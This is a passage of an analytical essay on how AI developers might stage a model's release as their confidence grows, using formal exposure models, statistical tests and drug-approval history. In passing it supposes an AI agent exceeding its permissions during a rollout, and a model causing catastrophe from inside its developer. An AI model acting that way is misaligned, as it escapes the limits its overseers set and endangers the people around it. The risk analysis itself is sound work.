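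*The Oracle's Gambit* supports the same conclusion. In its game, the defender's speed in writing and testing patches affects attacks and welfare more than any other ability. Faster installation also helps, because attackers would have almost no reason to reverse-engineer patches if users installed them within about two weeks instead of nine.

### How doubt should affect the window

The developer in *The Oracle's Gambit* is certain how capable the new model is. The random variations show how the best window changes with the estimates, but not what a developer should do when it isn't sure which estimate is right.

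Suppose a developer thinks defenders are equally likely to need 9 weeks or 15. Waiting 15 weeks instead of 9 reduces welfare by 6 × 0.05, or 0.3. If the extra weeks help only when defenders need them, there is a one-half chance that they help, so waiting is worthwhile if stopping too early would reduce welfare by more than 0.6. Uncertainty about how long defenders need can therefore justify a longer head start, but only if the harm from a short one is large compared with the loss from delay.

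The developer also doesn't have to set the release date at the start. After nine weeks, it can check how many serious flaws have patches and how many users have installed them. It can end a head start at any time but can't fully restore one, because attackers keep the exploits they have already written. This is a reason to plan a longer head start and shorten it if defenders finish early.

An open-ended window gives software makers less incentive to act because it sets no deadline. Earlier research on disclosure, which Landolt and colleagues build on, found that the best deadline is long enough to write a patch but short enough to put pressure on the maker. A developer could combine a deadline with a patching target by promising to release the model after 24 weeks, or sooner if most users have patches for 90% of the serious flaws that defenders found in the first month.

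Anthropic made the general release of Mythos-class models depend on better safeguards. By Anthropic's last count before Fable 5 came out, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source software.

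## How much exposure a given degree of confidence justifies

A developer that can limit exposure still has to decide how much to allow. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, it could release the model to everyone, to a few people or to nobody. A small formal analysis shows that whether a limited release is best depends on how fast harm grows as more people use the model, and on what the developer can learn from such a release.

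Let x be the share of full exposure, from 0 (nobody outside the company has the model) to 1 (everyone does). B is the benefit of full exposure, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and H is the harm at full exposure if it is. The examples use B = 10 and H = 1,000, so a dangerous model at full exposure would do 100 times as much harm as good.

### Harm in proportion to use

If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to use, the expected payoff is

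x(B − pH)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on x, so each extra user changes the payoff by the same amount. The developer should release the model to everyone if that amount is positive and to nobody if it is negative. The decision changes at p = B/H, which is 1% here. The earlier rule for findings gives the same cutoff, with a loss of 990 from clearing a dangerous model and 10 from restricting a safe one.

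At p = 0.9%, full release is worth 1 and half exposure is worth 0.5. At p = 1.1%, they are worth −1 and −0.5. A developer that chooses half exposure because it is unsure therefore halves its gain or loss. In this case, doubt alone doesn't justify a partial release, and the developer loses nothing by considering only full release or no release.

### Harm that grows faster than use

Now suppose that harm grows with the square of exposure, so that doubling exposure quadruples the harm. The payoff becomes

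xB − pHx²

Increasing exposure x adds benefit at the rate B and expected harm at the rate 2pHx. The two rates are equal at x = B/(2pH), which is the best level of exposure unless it is above 1, in which case the developer should release the model fully.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best exposure | Payoff at best exposure | Payoff of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
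| 1% | 50% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 25% | 1.25 | −10 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | −40 |

Here exposure can track confidence closely. Below full release, halving the chance of danger doubles the best exposure. Mistakes also reduce the payoff less. A developer that thinks p is 0.9% when it is 1.8% chooses 56% exposure and gets a payoff of zero, the same as if it had withheld the model. With proportional harm, the same mistake leads to full release and a payoff of −8.

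Harm can grow faster than use if the developer admits the safest users first. If the risk from each additional user rises steadily from zero, the first half of users account for only a quarter of the total harm. Trusted access follows this pattern to the extent that vetting sorts people by risk. Harm can also grow faster than use when attacks overwhelm the people who respond to them. If doubling the number of attacks also doubles how long each one goes unanswered, the total damage quadruples.

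A developer that picks its first users by lottery has no such advantage, because the average risk per user stays the same as the release widens. Sometimes harm grows more slowly than use, because the first attacker to get the model does most of the damage. Suppose harm grows with the square root of exposure, so that 1% exposure already brings 10% of the full harm. At p = 0.5%, full release is worth 5, but releasing the model to a tenth of users is worth −0.6. A small release is then worse than either a full release or no release. Harm from biological weapons may grow this way, and so may harm from any release in which one recipient could leak the weights.

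The order in which users get access also matters. If those who gain most come first, the first tenth of users might receive 19% of total benefit (from the formula 2x − x², where x is the share of users with access). Even if harm is proportional to exposure, the best exposure is then 1 − pH/(2B), which is 75% at p = 0.5%, 50% at 1% and zero at 2% or above. This is a formal argument for giving important defenders access first, separate from the advantage they gain by having the model before attackers.

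### What a first stage has to reveal

A developer may also release a model to a few people to find out whether it is dangerous. If p = 5% and harm is proportional to use, full release is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so withholding the model, which is worth zero, looks much better. The developer could instead release it at 1% exposure for one period, then withdraw it if harm shows or release it fully for another period of the same length if none does.

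Let d be the probability that the first stage reveals the danger if there is one. The expected payoff has three parts:

- the first stage: 0.01 × (10 − 50) = −0.4
- full release of a safe model: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- full release of a dangerous model that the first stage failed to expose: 0.05 × (1 − d) × (10 − 1,000) = −49.5 × (1 − d)

The total is 9.1 − 49.5 × (1 − d), which is positive only if d is above about 82%. Even if the first stage did no harm, d would have to be above 81%, because full release is worthwhile only if a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to less than 1%.

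If the stage would reveal the danger only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to 2.6%. The developer still shouldn't release the model fully, so it has lost 0.4 without learning anything that changes its decision. Three such stages in a row would be enough, because together they would reveal the danger 87.5% of the time, but only if each can reveal what the others missed. Watching the same 20 customers do the same work for three times as long probably wouldn't meet that condition.

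A small first stage can reach an 82% chance of detection only if the harm is spread over many incidents. Suppose a dangerous model at full exposure would cause separate incidents that together do 1,000 units of harm, and the developer notices every incident that occurs. At 1% exposure, the developer would see 1% of them on average. It would have an 82% chance of seeing at least one if the model would cause about 170 incidents at full exposure. If the model would cause fewer, the first stage would have to be larger to give the same chance.

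| Incidents at full exposure, if the model is dangerous | Best first stage | Chance that it reveals the danger | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 9.2 |
| 200 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 8% | 98% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 16% | 96% | 1.1 |
| 10 or fewer | None | | 0 |

All the rows have the same total harm and the same 5% chance of danger, so the value of a staged release depends on how the harm is divided among incidents. Staging is very valuable if a dangerous model would cause hundreds of smaller incidents. It is useless if the harm would come from one or two disasters, because the first stage would probably pass without incident even if the model were dangerous.

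### Thirty million clean sessions

Under the "rule of three" in statistics, if an event did not occur in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact calculation. If the true rate is r, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the rate at which that chance is 5%. When n is large, this limit is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

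A developer needs 30 million clean sessions to rule out a rate of one serious misuse in 10 million. If full exposure means 10 million sessions a day, a release at 1% exposure would take 300 days to produce them, and a full release would take three days. If one serious misuse occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million sessions. The test can also cause the harm it is supposed to rule out, since a model whose true rate is one in 10 million would produce three serious misuses, on average, in 30 million sessions.

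A "clean" session is only one in which nobody noticed a problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that zero recorded events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. A developer whose monitoring catches one serious misuse in ten needs 300 million apparently clean sessions instead of 30 million. A two-week follow-up would miss a cyberattack that the victim discovers after two months.

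The records also need to show the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car. It can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real hazard. They found that logs that count failures without recording the type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A developer's filters fail in the same two ways, so a count of filter errors is of little use unless it separates students who were wrongly blocked from attackers who were missed.

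Other evidence can reduce the number of clean trials a developer needs. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average American driver. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the average driver. The driving record then only has to roughly double the odds, from 9:1 (90% confidence) to 19:1 (95%). But the initial 90% confidence has to come from other evidence, such as design reviews and tests on closed tracks.

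### Clean records from vetted users

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, but then n counts only the members of the subgroup. If a developer records 30 million clean sessions from vetted companies, and none came from an attacker, then n is zero for attackers and the rule gives no upper limit on how often attackers' sessions would cause harm.

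Suppose, in the first-stage calculation, that there is a 50% chance that vetted users would never run into the danger, however long they used the model, because they don't try the things attackers try. The detection rate d then can't exceed 50%. Clean sessions could lower the chance of danger from 5% to 2.6% at best, so the developer could never justify full release on this evidence alone.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for self-driving cars that move from one set of driving conditions to another. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios from the new conditions justify 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%, and the gain levels off. The new conditions in this example were easier, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of the total instead of 14%, whereas a developer that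 moves from vetted users to the public is moving to harder conditions.

Red-teaming and bug bounties, whose participants behave like attackers, can fill part of this gap.

### Checking the evidence as it arrives

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of sessions in advance. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which lets a tester check the evidence after every observation and stop once it is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses.

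Suppose the tester is comparing two hypotheses, that the model is acceptable and leads to one serious misuse per 10 million sessions, or that it is dangerous and leads to one per million. The tester divides the probability of the record so far if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is acceptable, and updates this ratio as sessions accumulate. Each misuse multiplies the ratio by 10, and each million clean sessions multiplies it by about 0.41. If the tester will accept a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the release can widen when the ratio falls to 1/19 and must stop when it reaches 19.

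| Record | Decision |
|---|---|
| No misuse in 3.3 million sessions | Widen the release |
| One misuse | Continue to 5.8 million sessions, then widen if there is no other |
| Two misuses within the first 1.8 million sessions | Stop |

By Wald's approximations, this test takes about 1.9 million sessions on average if the model is dangerous and 4 million if it is acceptable. A fixed-length test with error rates at least as low needs about 6.3 million. The reduction is largest for dangerous models, where it is most useful.

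The test needs far fewer than 30 million sessions because it only has to distinguish a rate of one in 10 million from a rate ten times as high. Passing it with 3.3 million clean sessions does not prove that the rate is below one in 10 million. The number of sessions needed also depends on the developer's tolerance for wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that accepts only a 0.1% chance of this error needs 7.6 million clean sessions.

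Wald's test assumes that the rate of misuse stays the same, but attackers can change it in a day by publishing a jailbreak. Earlier clean sessions are then almost no evidence about later ones. Testers also have to choose the test's inputs. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), which applies a related method to self-driving cars, treats the required confidence as easy to set, typically at 95% or 99%, and the tester's initial belief about the system's safety as much harder to specify.

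### How fast the stages can grow

Aviation regulators face a similar problem when they certify a new aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. Tests on that scale can't show that a fleet will be safe for its whole life. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months go well, the larger record supports confidence in the next six months with more aircraft.

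Bishop and colleagues define a "confidence horizon" as the amount of further use before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon, but a growing fleet uses it up faster. The operator can therefore manage the risk by controlling how fast the fleet grows.

The safe rate of growth depends heavily on what the developer believed at the start. Suppose it began by treating every possible rate of serious misuse as equally likely. After n sessions without serious misuse, the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A million clean sessions give only a 50% chance that the next million will be clean. To be 90% sure of a clean next stage, the developer could allow only about 111,000 more sessions.

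If the developer instead starts out 90% confident that the system has no serious fault, 1,000 clean sessions are enough to make it 99.99% sure that the next million will also be clean. Aircraft makers can justify that initial confidence with decades of engineering practice, but AI developers can't justify it for their safeguards, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

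*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses how many users receive an ordinary software update at each stage of its release. The company sets a limit on total harm and a small acceptable probability, say 5%, of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the update's effect on users from the results so far. It then chooses the largest group for which total harm is unlikely to exceed the limit.

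Suppose the budget is $1 million, the release has five stages, and the estimated effect is zero with a standard error of $100 per user. Dividing the 5% among the stages gives each about 1%, so the first stage can include about 4,300 users (ignoring random differences between them). If later data halve the standard error and the budget is still intact, the next stage can include about 8,600.

The company gives more users the update as its confidence grows, even though harm is proportional to use, because it limits how much it could lose instead of maximizing its expected payoff. This is probably the most direct way to link exposure to confidence. The method works best when harm shows up in averages across many users, as slower page loads or lost sales do. It also assumes that one person's access to the update doesn't affect anyone else. However, an attacker with a dangerous model mostly harms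 people who aren't using it, and the worst harms are too rare to show up in an average.

### What economists find about gradual adoption

Economists have asked a similar question about how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector either adopts the technology or doesn't. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will come.

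Each sector faces an all-or-nothing choice, as in the proportional case above. But a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others, so some reach the cutoff for adoption earlier, and total adoption rises gradually. In the paper's main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The paper's formula gives the following adoption paths if the new technology improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

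| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best adoption at 2.6% growth | Best adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress eventually calls for slower adoption. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay loses a relatively small share of them. Private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes or a "regulatory sandbox" can correct this. The sandbox lets sectors where the damage would be low adopt freely and makes the others wait.

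The decades in the table come from assumed numbers about whole economies, so they can't be used to work out how many weeks a developer should wait. The reason for gradual adoption applies better to a developer's decision. Even if the developer must decide yes or no for each group of users, it can admit groups one at a time as its estimate of the danger falls, starting with those where a mistake would do the least damage.

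Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms come to light only through use, and sooner with more use. He finds that if society can reverse its adoption, the best choice is either full adoption or none, and that learning makes full adoption more attractive. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000 in each of two equally important periods, learning raises the highest probability of harm at which society should adopt from 1% to about 2%. Society should accept somewhat more risk in the first period because it can stop in the second if the harm appears.

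If adoption is permanent, the more widely society adopts the technology to learn about it, the more harm it must bear when it gets bad news. This adds a squared term to the payoff, so partial adoption can be best. With the same numbers, the best first step is full adoption at p = 0.5% and half adoption at p = 1%, as in the squared-harm model, and no adoption once p is somewhat above 1%.

The disagreement is mostly about where evidence comes from. Red-teaming, uplift trials and laboratory tests can reveal danger without a wide release, which favors waiting. A release reveals things that testers didn't think of, which favors using the model if the developer can withdraw it. Gans's argument for speed is therefore much stronger for hosted models than for open weights.

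In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a company that gains more from a good outcome, or suffers less from a bad one, than society does, and a regulator that doesn't know what the company knows. They prove that when adoption is irreversible, the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on exposure that changes as evidence arrives. The company may go slower than the cap if its private information is bad. Their result supports staged limits in principle, but the regulator still has to set the cap using its own estimates of benefit, harm and risk.

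### Which doubts a staged release reduces

A staged release can quickly settle doubts about problems that occur often and are visible to the developer. These include how often filters block harmless work, whether monitoring can handle real traffic, and whether common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, are increasing. Each stage produces thousands of observations, so the developer can estimate the rates well and has good reason to widen access as they improve.

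A staged release does much less to reduce doubt about rare disasters, because a small stage will usually pass without one even if the model is dangerous. The same is true of attackers whom the developer has kept out, and of abilities that people will unlock later with better tools. For these risks, something other than a clean record has to lower the chance of danger, such as adversarial testing or stronger safeguards. Limiting exposure can still reduce the expected harm in the meantime, but if that harm is proportional to use, the benefit falls by the same share.

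The developer also learns little from a small first stage about H, the harm at full exposure, unless it already knows how harm grows with use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people use with them.

Some danger also comes from the model's existence rather than from outside users. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the monthly risk from having a model of a given ability in operation "state hazard" and the risk from training a more capable one "step hazard". A constant state hazard of 1% a month adds up to an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. If the model could cause that catastrophe from inside the company, widening access slowly over the year would not lower that chance.

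According to Gan, extra time reduces the danger only if it is used for safety research. His main scenario takes its numbers from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as hazardous as the proposed limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. That would take at least 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the actual time could be much shorter or longer.

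## What drug approval in phases shows

For about sixty years, drug regulators have let drugs with uncertain effects reach more people in stages. A 1962 US law required companies to prove that a new drug was safe and effective and to get explicit approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, *Need for NAMs*, 2026). Under the earlier 1938 law, a company could sell a drug unless the FDA objected in time.

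### Three phases and a review

Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal data, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a "clinical hold". Holds are rare, but the FDA can impose one if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the researchers aren't qualified.

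| Stage | Main question | Who takes the drug | How many people | How long | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | Healthy volunteers, or patients if it is a cancer drug | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what side effects do patients have? | Patients with the disease | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
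| Phase 3 | Does it benefit these patients, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | Patients with the disease | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Nobody new | | Usually 6 to 12 months | 92% |

The last column comes from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data for 2014 to 2023. Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 470 reach phase 2, 132 reach phase 3, 72 reach FDA review and 67 reach the market.

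Phase 3 exposes 15 to 30 times as many people to a drug as phase 1, but the decision to advance from each phase is still yes or no. A drug that barely succeeds in phase 2 enters phase 3 just as one with excellent results does. The company usually decides whether to continue, and it may stop for commercial reasons, so the 47% isn't purely a measure of safety. Norstella points out that companies drop many drugs because a rival's drug is better or further ahead.

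The FDA's final review stops few drugs, partly because companies know what the agency will demand and abandon weak candidates earlier. A high pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the review has no effect.

Even phase 3 leaves considerable doubt about rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, up to 0.1% of all patients could still have it. If 10 million people then take the drug, that could mean up to 10,000 cases. Companies therefore often continue to study a drug after approval, in "phase 4" trials with several thousand people.

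Evidence from drug trials becomes more relevant with each phase because the participants become more like the patients who will eventually take the drug. Trusted access for AI models differs because the vetted users who come first are unlike attackers.

### Raising the dose by rule

Phases control how many people take a drug. Within phase 1, researchers also control how much each person takes, and they often write the rule for raising the dose before the trial starts. Many cancer trials use the "3+3" design:

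1. Three patients take the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect too severe to accept, the next three patients take the next dose up.
3. If one of the three has such a reaction, three more patients take the same dose. The researchers go up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the researchers stop raising the dose. They usually recommend the dose below, after trying it in six patients.

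If a dose causes a severe reaction in 20% of patients, the chance that none of three patients has one is 0.8³, or 51%. The chance that exactly one of the three does and none of the next three do is 38% × 51%, or 20%. Under this rule, the researchers therefore raise the dose 71% of the time.

| Patients the dose would harm | Chance that the researchers go to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
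| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

Doctors can apply the rule without a statistician, which helps explain its popularity. But each decision uses data from at most six patients and ignores the results at other doses. If a dose harms half of the people who take it, researchers following the rule will still move to a higher dose about one time in six.

The statisticians John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Larry Fisher proposed an alternative in 1990, the continual reassessment method. Cancer drugs often work better at higher doses, so researchers choose a target risk, such as a 25% chance of a severe reaction, and estimate how toxic each dose might be. After each patient or small group, they update these estimates and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

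Here is a simplified example with three doses. The researchers start with three equally likely views of the drug.

| Dose | Risk if the drug is mild | Risk if it is as expected | Risk if it is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| High | 10% | 35% | 60% |

Three patients take the low dose and none has a severe reaction. The chance of this result is 97% if the drug is mild, 73% if it is as expected and 34% if it is harsh. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drug is harsh falls from 33% to 17%. The estimated risk at the high dose, averaged over the three views, is now 27%, close to the target. Researchers usually aren't allowed to skip a dose, so the next three patients take the middle one.

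| Severe reactions at the middle dose | Estimated risk: low, middle, high | Next dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 5%, 11%, 20% | High |
| 1 of 3 | 13%, 23%, 35% | Middle |
| 2 of 3 | 22%, 34%, 49% | Low |

Every result changes the estimate for every dose, so the researchers keep using what they learned earlier. But if their initial views are badly wrong, the first few doses may be too high, so trials often add separate stopping rules.

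This is probably the closest that drug testing comes to adjusting exposure as confidence changes. It works with so few patients because the target risk is high and the reactions usually appear within weeks. An AI developer could use the same method to loosen a filter step by step, treating the share of harmless requests it blocks as the "toxicity". The method wouldn't work for a kind of misuse that occurs once in 10 million sessions.

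### TGN1412

On March 13, 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Two other volunteers received a placebo. The antibody was designed to activate immune cells called T cells very strongly. The starting dose looked cautious because it was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

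Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes of infusion, all six men were ill with a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory signals. They all needed intensive care and survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, reports that some had permanent injuries.

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the six men as having received the drug "simultaneously". They received it ten minutes apart, but gaps that short made little practical difference. If the staff had waited a day after the first man's infusion, they would almost certainly have stopped the trial with one man injured instead of six. Waiting a day between infusions would have added only five days to a process that takes years.

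*TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists low-level cytokine release in the monkeys and a lack of tests on human cells as warning signs before the trial. It also describes a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the molecule the drug targeted, which may explain why the "safe" dose was so wrong. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that animal tests identify only 19% of serious side effects in humans. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, but the London trial is a severe example of the problem they describe.

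An expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and in 2007 the European Medicines Agency published a guideline on reducing risks in first-in-human trials. Researchers now normally give the drug to one volunteer first and watch for reactions before treating the others.

Staggering doses helps only if someone acts on the first sign of harm. In Rennes, France, in January 2016, a volunteer taking repeated doses of the drug BIA 10-2474 went to the hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning, staff gave the other five members of his group another dose. The hospitalized volunteer died a week later. Similar compounds had already been tested in humans, which may have made this one seem safer than it was. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, a conference report, explains that the death led the European agency to revise its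 guideline, effective February 2018.

An AI developer could easily stagger a release. It could give a new agent to one organization for a day before giving it to the next 20, and agree in advance which events would stop the rollout. This would catch faults that appear quickly, such as an agent exceeding its permissions.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence than usual, provided the company runs a later trial to confirm that they work. This "accelerated approval" typically relies on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumors shrink, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. If the later trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Accelerated approval resembles releasing an AI model on provisional evidence, and it has three decades of results.

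*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed every cancer approval of this kind from 1992 to 2022. It counted each use of a drug separately, since one drug may treat several cancers. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered a shorter period and estimated how many patients in Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, received the drugs.

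| | Tibau and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 90, from 2012 to 2020 |
| Confirmed | 102 (61%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 30 (18%) | 16 (18%) |
| Unresolved in late 2024 | 34 (20%) | 23 (26%) |

The final share of confirmed approvals in the longer study will be between 61% and 82%, depending on how the unresolved cases turn out. The 61% figure is the more realistic guide to those cases, because a long delay is itself a warning sign. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time to full approval was 2.3 years for drugs whose later trials showed a high benefit and 3.9 years for the others.

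The word "confirmed" also suggests stronger evidence than many of these uses had. For the 102 confirmed uses, the trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer.

Bad results can take years to lead to a drug's withdrawal. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that the slowest withdrawal among US approvals based on trials without a comparison group took 10.1 years. Of 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadline. Outside cancer, the FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial had failed by 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023.

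### Who took the drugs that failed

Once the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, any doctor can prescribe it, with no limit on the number of patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 Medicare patients received drugs during the early-access period, and that 30,374 of them (17%) took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. That is an average of about 1,900 patients per withdrawn use, compared with 2,800 per confirmed use, a much smaller difference than the later evidence would have justified.

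Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still added 76,164 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Nobody could have known in advance which three, so a stricter FDA might have delayed them too. But more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit.

In December 2022, Congress tried to shorten the time between a drug's accelerated approval and confirmation of its benefit. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards, and can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The evidence for this reform is encouraging, since full approval took a median of 2.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years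 when it wasn't. Part of the difference may be because companies start trials earlier for their most promising drugs, and nearly all the approvals in both studies came before the reform.

AI developers could copy the reform more easily than the original program. A developer that releases a model based on a proxy, such as a benchmark score, could start an uplift trial before the launch and let the wider access expire on a fixed date unless the results are good. Access would then narrow by default if doubts remained, whereas a drug under accelerated approval stays on the market until someone acts to remove it.

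### Restricted distribution

The FDA can also approve a dangerous drug but restrict how people get it. A 2007 law lets it require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The mildest kind is leaflets or letters to doctors. The strictest resembles trusted access. Doctors and pharmacies must get certified, patients must enroll in a registry, and the pharmacy must check that a patient has had the required tests before dispensing each supply.

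Such programs can let the FDA approve a drug it would otherwise refuse. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on the condition that patients used contraception and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests.

The safety requirements attached to an approved drug can be a heavy burden, as they were for clozapine. It is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment, but it occasionally causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Its FDA safety program, or REMS, required patients to have blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and then monthly for as long as they took the drug. Doctors had to report the results to a central registry.

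In November 2021, the clozapine program moved to a new computer system. So many doctors and pharmacists couldn't access it that the FDA told pharmacies they could dispense the drug without the registry's authorization, because stopping clozapine suddenly can be dangerous. A month later, a similar changeover kept patients from getting isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the clozapine requirements. The agency stopped expecting people to comply in February 2025 and formally ended the program in June. It concluded that the registry was making it harder for patients to get the drug and was no longer needed to keep them safe, though it still recommends the blood tests.

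The harm a restriction does is easy to underestimate because the people it deters don't appear in its records. Suppose 10,000 patients could benefit from a drug that prevents one death for every 200 people who take it. A registry prevents one fatal side effect but deters 5% of the patients. The drug would have prevented 2.5 deaths among those 500 people, so the registry causes more deaths than it prevents. If it deterred 2%, the two numbers would be equal. Developers that run trusted access programs could look for the same effect by asking eligible defenders why they never applied or gave up halfway.

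### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has been changing its approval process quickly. In June 2025, it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, aiming to review these drugs in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary and a colleague wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the default requirement for approval would become one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two trials.

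A second trial makes approving an ineffective drug much less likely. By the usual statistical standard, an ineffective drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. But a second trial also delays effective drugs. *From Signal to Certainty*, which argues for more than one trial for the lung disease COPD, puts the median cost of such a trial at $19 million and the average length of a phase 3 trial at 38 months. It notes that the FDA already accepted a single trial when a second would be unethical or, as with some rare diseases, infeasible.

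Makary resigned in May. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, backtracked on policies Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. Companies planning a three-year trial therefore can't be sure which standard will apply when it ends. Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner, as Bascom and Cooper report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

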